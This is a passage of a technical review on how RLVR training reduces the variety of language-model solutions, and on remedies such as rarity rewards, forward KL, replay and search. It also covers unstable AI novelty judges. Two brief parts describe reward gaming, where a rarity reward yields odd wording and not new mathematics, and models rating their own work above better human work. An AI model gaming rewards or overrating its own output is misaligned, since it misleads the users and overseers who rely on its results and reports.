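|---|---|---|---|---|
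| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think model's training examples came from only two other models, which may explain its steep early loss of diversity. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on examples from more sources, which restored some of the diversity. On average, reinforcement learning had little effect on diversity in either model, but on GSM8K it removed 37% of the base diversity from the Instruct model.

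A third set of models, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of its diversity. These models had also learned much less than the Think model, scoring 50% to 61% on GSM8K compared with its 93%. The base model scored 56%. The softmax formula predicts little narrowing when training has barely changed the success rate, so this result may be consistent with the Countdown results.

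Some of the lost diversity was mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement using only correct outputs. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one programming benchmark and less than 10% on another. Training's removal of wrong outputs therefore explains most of the loss in programming but less than half of it in mathematics.

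They also estimated the effective number of different kinds of output, which is 1 if all outputs mean the same and 16 if all 16 are completely different. On GSM8K, this number was about 1.7 for the base model's correct outputs and between 1.3 and 1.6 for those of the Think and Instruct models after training. The comparison may understate the narrowing, because the base model had only about 8.5 correct outputs per problem, against about 15 after training, and a larger set has more room for variety. But the base model's correct outputs were already similar, so training could not have removed much variety.

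These figures cover only final answers, because Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning before measuring. Two traces could use different methods and still end in nearly identical answers. Zhou and Li's measurements of Olmo suggest that reinforcement learning preserved variety in the reasoning fairly well. The entropy of the model's first calculations fell only from 1.27 to 1.14, while pass@64 rose from 78.4% to 82.8%.

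Less variety among correct answers also makes majority voting less useful. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. The RL-Zero mathematics model's correct answers were twice as diverse as those of a Think model with its reasoning switched off. Majority voting raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 points and the Think model's by 7.

### Interference between problems

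The softmax model leaves out the effect of shared parameters, through which training on one problem can make solutions to another less likely. Nguyen and colleagues approximate the effect of a small update as

Δ log p(y′) ≈ η A (g · g′)

Here η is the learning rate and A measures how much better the trained solution scored than average. Moving the parameters along the vector g makes the trained solution more likely, and moving them along g′ makes another solution y′ more likely. If g and g′ point in partly opposite directions, rewarding one solution makes the other less likely.

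Nguyen and colleagues saved four base-model responses to each training problem and tracked the probability of the correct ones during training. Their probability fell, and after about 300 of 500 steps, the average pass@256 dropped below the base model's. If training had only moved probability from wrong solutions to correct ones, keeping the correct ones in their original proportions, every correct response would have become more likely. The fall in probability therefore shows that training made some of the model's own correct solutions less likely, although a change in writing style could explain part of it. Across saved models, larger falls in probability were also associated with larger losses in pass@128.

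Their clearest example concerns whole methods. Qwen2.5-Math models can solve a problem by writing code or by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on Minerva, one of the test sets. Training gradually replaced code with ordinary language, even on Minerva. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 on Minerva still rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, but its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

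To reduce interference, Nguyen and colleagues trained only on problems the model got wrong with greedy decoding, and added a penalty for making the base model's outputs less likely. The trained model scored 30.4% pass@1 and 71.7% pass@256 on Minerva. They made both changes together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

### From lost strategies to falling accuracy

Losing alternatives may eventually reduce single-attempt accuracy too. *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) reports that accuracy often rose for much of training and then dropped abruptly. The paper found this in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, two of its variants, and GRPO plus either of two penalties for drifting from the base model.

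They explain the drop in terms of strategies, which they define as groups of traces that respond similarly to training. Two traces belong to the same strategy if an update that favours one also favours the other, and if both respond similarly to updates on other traces. On MATH500, these groups largely matched the solution methods that a language model identified in the traces.

Huang and colleagues prove that training puts almost all of a problem's probability on one strategy under conditions that include a very small learning rate, long traces and a success rate that stays between 0 and 1. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if one strategy's reward exceeds the others' by enough relative to β. This second theorem assumes that each strategy's average reward is fixed, so it doesn't contradict the formula for p*, which keeps every correct trace in proportion. A model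 that can learn to carry out a weaker strategy correctly doesn't have to abandon it.

Huang and colleagues' argument that narrowing causes the drop in accuracy is less convincing. It relies on a lower bound on the number of strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy, but the bound includes an unspecified constant that depends on the starting model, so it doesn't rule out a model that solves every problem reliably in one way. On one MATH500 problem, Zhou and Li found that RLVR raised accuracy from 80% to 100% while the number of different correct first calculations fell from ten to two. Accuracy also didn't collapse on GPQA, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its four answer choices, which violate an assumption of their theorem.

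Training experiments with Mesh Learning give stronger evidence that keeping several strategies helps. The method gives the model four hints per training problem, each suggesting a different approach, and adds a term that stops any one approach from growing much faster than the others. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 with Mesh Learning and 43.3% with GRPO, a difference of about four problems out of 30. At 128 attempts, Mesh Learning led the other methods by 32.6 points. GRPO still scored 43.3% when given the same hints without the balancing term, so the hints alone don't explain the gain.

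## Methods that keep rare correct solutions

Mesh Learning changes what training rewards to keep the model's range of solutions from narrowing. Other methods reintroduce old solutions during training, combine several sets of weights, or change how the model searches without changing its weights. Most of these methods gain only a few points when the model is allowed many attempts (large k), and several lose some single-attempt accuracy.

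### Higher rewards for rare solutions

One remedy is to pay more for a correct solution that the model seldom writes. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, tried this on Lean proofs, where the proof checker ensures that every rewarded solution is sound. They found that ordinary GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs among its attempts. Their reward is

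r = R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G)

R is 1 if the proof passes and 0 if it fails. G is the number of attempts, which was 32 in the paper's runs. The rank goes from 0 for the most likely attempt to 31 for the least likely. A wrong proof gets a reward of 0 at any rank, while a correct proof gets 0.75 if it is the most likely attempt and about 0.99 if it is the least likely.

On 200 new theorems, GRPO did better than the base model with up to 16 attempts but worse with hundreds. The rarity reward improved results a lot at high numbers of attempts but made them slightly worse at one and two. In a longer run on 11,000 theorems, the rarity reward raised pass@32 from the base model's 78.3% to 84.3%, and pass@128 from 83.1% to 88.8%.

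That run also used a stronger KL penalty and updated the model twice on each batch. The stronger penalty alone stopped pass@k from falling but barely raised it above the base model's. Repeating the updates helped even without the rarity reward, because once the common proofs reach the limit on how much one batch can raise their probability, only the rarer ones keep becoming more likely. But each extra update added about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise took about 190 seconds.

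The same reward did badly on problems with numerical answers. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) tested it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on six mathematics benchmarks. Average pass@1 fell from 36.7% to 23.8%, and pass@8 from 59.9% to 56.5%. After training, the responses differed more in their overall text but contained a smaller share of distinct equations, so the reward may have encouraged odd wording instead of different mathematics. Checking against an answer key does little to prevent this, because any trace that ends in the right number passes.

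Sinha and colleagues propose a stronger correction, which divides each reward by the probability of the outcome. In the softmax model, this cancels the advantage of common solutions, and all correct solutions end up equally likely. But it multiplies the reward for a solution with 1% probability by 100, even if the solution is wrong and the verifier passed it by mistake. Training can also avoid favouring common solutions by penalising wrong attempts without rewarding correct ones. *CoRPO* (2025) describes earlier work in which this improved pass@k at every k.

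### Training for success in k attempts

Ordinary RLVR rewards each attempt separately, while pass@k training rewards a group of k attempts if at least one of them passes. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) derives the effect on a single attempt by averaging over every group of k that could be drawn from the sample. The table uses the paper's formula to show how strongly training reinforces each correct attempt when there are eight attempts and k = 4.

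| Correct attempts out of 8 | GRPO | Pass@4 training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0 |

When five attempts are correct, any group of four contains at least one correct attempt, so there is nothing left to improve. Like Bayesian Boundary Gating, the method focuses its updates on problems the model rarely solves.

Pass@k training doesn't favour the rarer of two correct solutions to the same problem, because it gives all correct attempts the same weight. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, point out that on any one problem the pass@k update has the same direction as the ordinary update and differs only in size. Rare solutions benefit indirectly, because pass@k training stops reinforcing the common ones earlier than ordinary training does.

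Chen and colleagues report higher pass@k and equal or higher pass@1. On a set of puzzles, a 7-billion-parameter model trained first for pass@k and then in the ordinary way outscored GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. The main drawback is the number of attempts that training requires. Separate groups required 128 attempts per problem, but overlapping groups drawn from 32 attempts gave similar results. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) extends the objective to graded rewards by training for the best reward among k attempts.

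In other experiments, pass@1 fell, which Barakat and colleagues attribute to interference between problems. Suppose the model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, and an update changes these rates to 58% and 6%. Average pass@1 falls by half a point, but average pass@8 rises by 2.7 points, because the model almost always solves the easier problem within eight attempts at either rate. Training for pass@8 would therefore favor this update, even though it makes the model less accurate on average when it has only one attempt.

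### The direction of the KL penalty

The usual penalty for drifting from the base model is the reverse KL divergence. Swapping the two models gives the forward KL:

reverse KL = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/p₀(y))

forward KL = Σ p₀(y) log(p₀(y)/p(y))

Here p is the trained model and p₀ the base model. Reverse KL weights each solution by its probability under the trained model, so a solution that the trained model has dropped contributes almost nothing. Forward KL uses the probability under the base model instead, so the penalty keeps growing as the trained model's probability of writing the solution approaches zero. The table shows both divergences for a base model that writes one correct solution 99% of the time and another 1%.

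| Rarer solution after training | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| 0.0001% | 0.010 | 0.082 |

Sampling adds to the difference between reverse and forward KL. Training estimates reverse KL from the current model's attempts, which no longer include the lost solution, and forward KL from the base model's attempts, which still include it.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a method called DPH-RL on this idea. Before training, the base model attempts each problem eight times. Problems that it solves at least six or seven times, depending on the model, go into a rehearsal set, where the penalty keeps the base model's correct solutions likely. The model trains on the other problems with ordinary reinforcement learning and no penalty.

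They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries on the Bird benchmark and also tested it on Spider, which uses different databases. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both models with their average, so it also penalises dropped solutions.

| Training | Bird, one attempt | Bird pass@16 | Spider, one attempt | Spider pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
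| GRPO | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |
| DPH-RL, Jensen–Shannon | 62.8% | 72.4% | 76.0% | 84.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon on all problems | 57.4% | 76.6% | 71.8% | 90.3% |

Forward KL did no better than reverse KL on Bird, but it did better on Spider and on mathematics, which the training didn't cover. There, the average score over several attempts was 60.4% before training, 48.5% after training with reverse KL and 61.0% with forward KL. Applying the penalty to every problem best preserved accuracy at 16 attempts, but it lowered single-attempt accuracy below GRPO's.

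The gain may come more from rehearsal than from the choice of divergence. In practice, the forward KL version trains the model on stored correct solutions, and Li and colleagues compare it to replaying past experience.

Direct comparisons of forward and reverse KL have given conflicting results. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more random than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found forward KL clearly better, but it measured drift from an adjusted version of the current model instead of the base model.

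Huang and colleagues prove that forward KL can't fully protect a strategy that has a lower average reward than another. Suppose two strategies start at 50% each, their average rewards differ by 0.2, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.01. At the optimum, forward KL reduces the weaker strategy's probability from 50% to about 2.4%, while reverse KL reduces it to about two billionths. At 2.4%, the strategy would still appear regularly in samples, so training could improve it.

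### Replaying solutions that are disappearing

A reward can only reinforce solutions that the model still writes. Li, Galhotra and Cardie simulated 900 training runs in which two groups of solutions earned the same reward. In 92% of the runs, within 1,000 steps, at least one group became so rare that a batch of attempts contained, on average, less than one of its solutions. The group recovered over the next 200 steps in only 2.6% of these cases.

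Their method, Targeted Adaptive Replay (TAR), therefore stores solutions before training. The base model writes 128 attempts per problem, and TAR keeps up to three correct ones that differ most in their text. During training, it compares each stored solution's average log-probability per token under the base model and the current model. If this has fallen by b, TAR trains on the solution with weight

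g = 1 − e^(−b)

The weight is zero if the typical token hasn't become less likely, and 0.1 if it has become 10% less likely. Within the solution, TAR applies the correction only to tokens that have become less likely. The table shows averages over the six benchmarks for two Qwen2.5 models.

| Training | 0.5B pass@1 | 0.5B pass@8 | 1.5B pass@1 | 1.5B pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 44.2% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
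| GRPO | 24.8% | 45.4% | 37.9% | 60.2% |
| DPH-RL | 24.0% | 45.1% | 38.5% | 58.1% |
| GRPO with constant replay | 21.7% | 45.3% | 37.6% | 59.3% |
| TAR | 24.9% | 46.9% | 41.2% | 61.1% |

Constantly replaying the same stored solutions hindered the model, so the timing of the correction matters. TAR scored only 0.9 to 1.5 points higher than GRPO with eight attempts per problem, but it preserved individual solutions much better. Only 0% to 4% of the base model's correct solutions became at least ten times less likely, and this held even for solutions that TAR hadn't stored and solutions to new problems.

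TAR needs 128 attempts at each of 7,500 problems, or 960,000 in total, before training begins. It can store only solutions that appear in those attempts, and a solution with a probability of 0.1% per attempt has a 12% chance of appearing in 128 attempts. Nobody has shown that the method works on large models.

### Combining sets of weights

Averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier version can also restore variety. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) found that during supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 kept rising while pass@k peaked early and then fell. They set every parameter halfway between its values in an early and a late saved model. The averaged model matched or beat the late one at a single attempt and recovered nearly all the lost pass@k. When a vote or a learned scorer chose among several samples, the averaged model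 did 5% to 7% better on MATH500.

They explain the effect by how success rates vary between problems. A model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same average pass@1 as a model that always solves one and never the other, but its average pass@4 is 94% rather than 50%. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy but pushed the success rates on individual problems toward 0 and 1. A higher temperature evened out these rates but lowered accuracy, while averaging the weights evened them out and raised accuracy. The method takes little extra work if developers have kept an early version. It recovered much less on Countdown, where Zhou and Li averaged only some layers after reinforcement learning.

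Developers can also spread the training across several adapters, small sets of extra weights that training adjusts while the original model stays fixed. In *Adapter Thickets*, Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026) compared one adapter trained on 2,000 problems with 16 adapters, each trained on a different sixteenth of those problems. Total training was the same, and every method took a vote over 160 responses. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems and puzzles.

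| Model | Untrained | One adapter | 16 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.3% | 51.6% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.8% | 59.0% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.5% | 67.8% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.6% | 51.5% | 57.0% |

The single adapter raised pass@1 for all four models, by 0.7 to 9.7 points, but for three of them, voting over its responses gave worse results than voting over the untrained model's. As training went on, its responses increasingly shared the same mistakes, which voting can't correct. Llama's voting accuracy peaked at 58.5% a quarter of the way through training and then fell by seven points.

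Splitting the training across separate adapters avoided most of this damage but lost part of the single-attempt gain. For the two models that gained most from RLVR, using eight or more adapters kept 63% to 78% of that gain. Much of the benefit came from training each adapter less. Stopping a single adapter early worked about as well as using two or four, although eight or sixteen usually did better.

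Evolution strategies look for better weights by trial and error. The program makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the parameters of each, and scores their answers. It then moves the model toward the noise that scored well:

θ_new = θ + (α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

Here θ is the model's parameters, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, zᵢ is that copy's reward relative to the average, and α is the step size. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO at equal compute. GRPO gained more on average with one attempt, while evolution strategies gained more with 16 and 32. After training on GSM8K, GRPO fell below the base model at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons.

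Their explanation starts from the advantage of sampling from different models. Two copies that solve a problem 90% and 10% of the time will solve it at least once 91% of the time, while two that each solve it half the time will do so 75% of the time. But training ends with one model, so the explanation holds only if the final update preserves enough of the copies' combined success. Evolution strategies may also have preserved more because they changed the model's answers less, which would fit their smaller gain in single-attempt success.

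### Searching from unlikely openings

Search can restore some variety without any training. On Countdown, the trained model lost solutions mainly because it rarely chose their openings, though it could still finish many of them. *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) forces a model to try openings it would rarely choose. It ranks the possible first tokens by probability and starts a trace from those ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, following the Fibonacci sequence up to 89. It completes each trace greedily. Where the model's confidence first falls below 0.2, it goes back a step and tries two alternatives. Giving several research agents different starting directions applies the same idea to whole projects.

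With Llama-3.1-8B, this method scored 41.7% on GSM8K, compared with 17.9% for greedy decoding and 28.5% for a majority vote. An earlier method that starts from the most probable first tokens scored 36.3%. Over three models and three benchmarks, however, the spread-out openings beat the earlier method in only four of nine comparisons, though the earlier method had the advantage of using advance information about the form of the answer. An unlikely first token may also change only the wording. The program then groups answers with similar meanings and picks the group with the most total confidence, so it can still discard a correct trace that the spread-out openings produced.

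Evolutionary program search protects unusual candidates for longer. A language model rewrites existing programs, an automatic test scores the results, and the best become the starting point for further rewriting. If all programs compete directly, descendants of an early leader can soon replace the rest. A novelty archive records the kinds of behaviour already seen and favours programs that behave differently. Separate populations let a weaker approach improve before it has to compete with the leader. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, uses such populations and periodically restarts the weakest populations with programs from the others. Both techniques use computing time on programs that currently score worse, and most of these never match the leader's score.

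### What CORE guarantees

Some searches discard a partial solution only after proving that it can't succeed. In *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes one decision at a time and a verifier checks the result. When a check fails, the verifier looks for a conflict core, a set of decisions that no valid solution contains together. The search returns to the latest decision in the core, changes it, and never tries that combination again.

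Suppose the task is to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6, using each number once. If the model begins with 1 + 3 = 4, that leaves 4, 4 and 6, which can't make 24. The verifier can confirm this by trying every combination. The first step alone is then the core, so the search returns directly to it without revisiting any later steps. Starting with 3 ÷ 4 instead can lead to 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4) = 24.

CORE never prunes a valid solution, and finds one whenever one exists, under six conditions:

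- Every conflict core it stores is sound, meaning that no valid solution contains it.
- Each decision has finitely many options, and solutions have a maximum length.
- The model eventually proposes every legal option each time the search returns to a decision.
- The verifier never rejects the beginning of a valid solution.
- The final check accepts all valid solutions and nothing else.
- The search doesn't run out of time or budget.

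Proposing every possible step is the hardest condition for a language model to meet. In a graph-colouring problem with three colours, a program can list all the options, but the next step of a proof could be any of an enormous number of statements, and a model samples only a few. If the right step has a probability of 0.1%, four samples include it 0.4% of the time, and about 3,000 are needed to include it 95% of the time. Even then, the samples don't show whether the list is complete. Sound checking therefore prevents a rare correct step from being deleted, but the search can still miss a solution if the model never proposes that step.

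In Song and colleagues' experiments with language models, the program requested four options per decision and allowed at most 32 verifier calls per problem, so the guarantee didn't apply. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, CORE still solved 75.9% of the problems, using 10.9 verifier calls per problem. Tree of Thoughts, an established method that explores several partial solutions at once, solved 72.5% and used 18.6 calls per problem. These results suggest that CORE searches efficiently when a reliable checker exists, but they don't show whether it finds solutions the model rarely produces.

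### Telling correct solutions from wrong ones

Keeping a rare solution is useful only if a later step can identify it as correct. Dang and colleagues point out that pass@k is the accuracy of choosing the best of k attempts with a perfect scorer. Actual selection rules are far less accurate. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote at least one correct answer among 160 responses on 89.6% of the problems, but a vote over the same responses was right on only 51.3%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 92.8% and 69.5%. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the gap overstates how much sound reasoning the vote discarded.

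Using 16 adapters narrowed the smaller model's gap from 38 points to 36. Learned scorers don't reliably close the gap either, and the best one Xie and colleagues tested barely beat voting.

Suppose one of the methods above doubles a correct solution's probability from 0.5% to 1%. The chance that the solution appears at least once among 160 responses then rises from 55% to 80%. A proof checker or a good test suite would identify it whenever it appears, so the chance of solving the problem would rise by the same amount. In a vote, the solution would get about two of the 160 votes instead of about one, and it would still lose to any wrong answer that the model repeats more often.

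## Research ideas: repetition, selection and discovery

Many research problems have no test suite or proof checker to identify good ideas, which must be new to the field as well as sound. An idea that a model repeats often can still be new to the field, so repetition does harm mainly by leaving fewer different ideas to choose from. The selection method then determines whether the best of them is chosen.

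### How often models repeat ideas

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of several topics in language-model research. They counted two ideas as duplicates if a text-comparison model rated their similarity above 0.8. Only about 200 of the 4,000 (5%) were distinct, and new ideas became scarcer as the model wrote more.

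If a model sampled evenly from 200 ideas, the first 1,000 samples would include about 199 of them, and the next 3,000 would add only one. Real models sample unevenly, so uncommon ideas keep appearing, but slowly. An idea with a probability of one in 4,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in 4,000 samples.

The ideas still looked new when people read them one at a time. Researchers who didn't know which ideas came from the model rated its ideas as more novel than those of human experts, by 5.6 to 4.8 on a ten-point scale. A reader who sees one idea can't tell that the model has written it dozens of times.

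Some of that apparent quality disappeared when people tried the ideas out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers to carry out projects based on ideas from the model or from experts. Reviewers scored the finished projects, and scores fell more for the model's ideas than for the experts' on every measure, including novelty. Ideas can also look new to a reader who doesn't know the earlier work. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Gupta and Pruthi asked experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-written research documents. The experts judged that 24% paraphrased existing work or borrowed heavily from it.

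Using several models adds less variety than one might expect. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The responses fell mainly into two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. A one-line metaphor leaves much less room for detail than a research plan, but the result is a reason not to treat agreement between models as independent support for an idea.

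Several causes probably contribute to the loss of variety. Developers train models on overlapping collections of text, and increasingly on text written by other models. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, the largest loss came when the reasoning model trained on examples from just two other models. Human preferences may add to the effect. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who compare responses tend to favour familiar text, so training on their choices makes typical responses more common. When asked for several responses with their probabilities, a model produced creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as when asked directly for one response. At least some of the missing variety could therefore be recovered without retraining.

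### Training on the results of experiments

Researchers can often test an idea about how to train a model by running it. Si and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. Their system turned a model's ideas into code, ran the experiments, and used the results to look for better ideas. The two tasks were to train a small language model faster and to improve a model's mathematical reasoning through further training.

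They compared two ways of learning from the results. In evolutionary search, the model saw the results of earlier ideas and proposed new ones. Within ten rounds, this cut the training time in the first task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes. In the second task, it produced a method that reached 69.4% accuracy, compared with 48.0% for the GRPO baseline. But the search usually stopped improving early.

The other method was reinforcement learning, which trained the idea generator itself, using each experiment's result as the reward. The average idea improved but the best idea didn't, because the model converged on a few simple ideas.

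An average can rise this way even when every reward is accurate. Suppose 1% of a model's ideas improve a benchmark by ten points and the rest do nothing. The average gain is 0.1 points, and a batch of 100 ideas has a 63% chance of containing a ten-point idea. If training then leads the model to propose only a safe change worth one point, the average gain is ten times as high, but no idea gains more than one point. Researchers can discard 99 failed experiments if the hundredth succeeds, so the trained model is usually worse for them. Rewarding the best result in a group of attempts, as pass@k training does for solved problems, would suit researchers better.

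Si and colleagues' experiment is the closest parallel in research to the narrowing that RLVR causes on problems with known answers. A model's misjudgement of the ideas cannot explain the narrowing they found, because the rewards came from experimental results.

### AI judges of novelty

Testing every idea is often too expensive, so many idea-generation systems have a language model rate the ideas first and drop those it considers unoriginal. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models judge originality. They used reviews to sort papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, into two groups. The novel group contained highly rated papers whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed. The less novel group contained poorly rated papers whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised. The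 models saw only the abstracts, without experimental results.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated a third group of ideas, given only the name of a research area and a request for a novel idea. Sternlicht and colleagues assumed that each of these was less novel than the top human paper it was paired with. To check this, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which ideas came from the model. These included 25 pairs that the strongest judge had got wrong. The professor chose the human idea every time and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

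Small changes to the instructions had large effects. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked it to choose the novel one. Another only asked which idea was novel. When GPT-5.4 compared human ideas with generated ones, its accuracy was 52.6 percentage points lower with the second prompt, falling below 50%, and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. The accuracy score counts ties as errors, so ties may account for part of the drop.

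This instability doesn't depend on the assumption about the generated ideas. If a judge gives different verdicts on the same pair, at least one verdict must be wrong, whichever idea is more novel.

Results on human papers also did not predict which judge would be steadier on generated ideas. When both ideas came from people, the same change of prompt moved Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 21 points and GPT-5.4's by only about seven. GPT-5.4 would therefore have looked like the safer choice, but it was more sensitive to the prompt than Claude Opus 4.6 when judging generated ideas.

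The table shows macro-F1 scores for judges who rated the novel human papers and the generated ideas one at a time. Macro-F1 averages performance on novel and non-novel ideas, and 100 is perfect. Judges given the standard prompt were warned not to give credit for trivial innovations.

| Judge | Standard prompt | Without the warning | With related papers | With less reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
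| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.1 | 81.8 | 67.6 | not available |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 76.6 | 81.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0 | 69.3 | 73.0 | 76.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.5 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 67.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 76.6 |

Removing the warning helped three judges and hurt two. Neither more reasoning nor showing judges five related papers reliably helped. A newer model with unlimited literature search scored 78, which was 11 points below Opus 4.6 with only the five papers, and cost ten times as much. Two systems built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

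Judges this unstable can also distort comparisons between idea generators. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared a stronger model's ideas with a weaker one's, changing the judge's prompt altered a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The stronger model's win rate moved by up to 29 percentage points. A reported gain in novelty may therefore come from the wording of the judge's instructions.

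Even a stable judge would let through many poor ideas when good ones are rare, just as learned scorers let through wrong solutions. If ten of 1,000 ideas are good, and a judge accepts 80% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones, researchers would have to examine about 26 accepted ideas to find each good one. A second judge would help only if it made different mistakes from the first.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. In the 2024 study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, they agreed with one another on only 56.1% of a balanced set of ideas, where guessing would give 50%. The best AI judge agreed with them 53.3% of the time. Sternlicht and colleagues avoided much of this disagreement by keeping only papers at the extremes, which should have made the judges' task easier.

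### Do judges prefer familiar ideas?

The evidence doesn't establish that judges consistently prefer familiar ideas, because they make mistakes in both directions. Such a bias would especially harm unusual research.

Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten cases in which the judge switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one after reading related papers. In one, the judge had correctly considered a combination of two concepts novel, but after reading separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a simple combination of existing parts. This error would discard original work. In another case, the judge had correctly described a weak idea as a broad mixture of known components, but called it novel when none of the retrieved papers contained the same mixture, which would waste an experiment on an old idea.

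When a comparison included generated ideas, removing the warning against trivial innovations from the instructions made every judge perform worse. This change made little difference to most judges when both ideas came from people. Judges may therefore tend to give generated ideas too much credit for combining known methods, unless told not to.

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Its system looks for biases by having a large model rewrite the worse of two answers to appeal to a suspected preference. If a judge then makes more mistakes, the system records the bias as real. The system also found a preference for answers that exactly match a reference text, which favours the familiar.

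This is weak evidence about research. The judges were open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and they compared answers to questions in areas such as mathematics and programming. A bias counted as confirmed if it raised the error rate at all, so some confirmed biases may reflect chance. The biases found for each model raised its error rate by an average of 6.9 points, a figure that covers dozens of different biases.

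Neither study measures how often judges reject an exceptional idea from a model. Sternlicht and colleagues labelled all the generated ideas as less novel, so their test can detect when a judge praises a poor idea but not when a judge rejects an exceptional one. To measure how often that happens, researchers would have to carry out a random sample of rejected ideas and count how many succeed.

Models' preference for their own work is a separate problem. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research organisation Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work. No model met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people.

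A model that sticks with its first attempt doesn't write alternatives, and if it also prefers its own work, it may reject a better alternative even when one is available. Such a model would gain little from generating more ideas unless someone else chose among them. But Epoch's tasks resemble ordinary professional research, where quality depends on many judgements that no program can check. Models have done far better on problems where a program can check the whole result.

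### A new algorithm for an old problem

The clearest counterexample to the idea that models only repeat what is familiar comes from theoretical computer science. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, which is known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Researchers used the hypothesis to derive many results about the difficulty of other problems, as the theorist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity.

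In October 2026, models at two companies proved the exponential time hypothesis false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. According to its provenance statement, an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, about the length of 100 novels. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. An internal OpenAI model independently proved a similar result.

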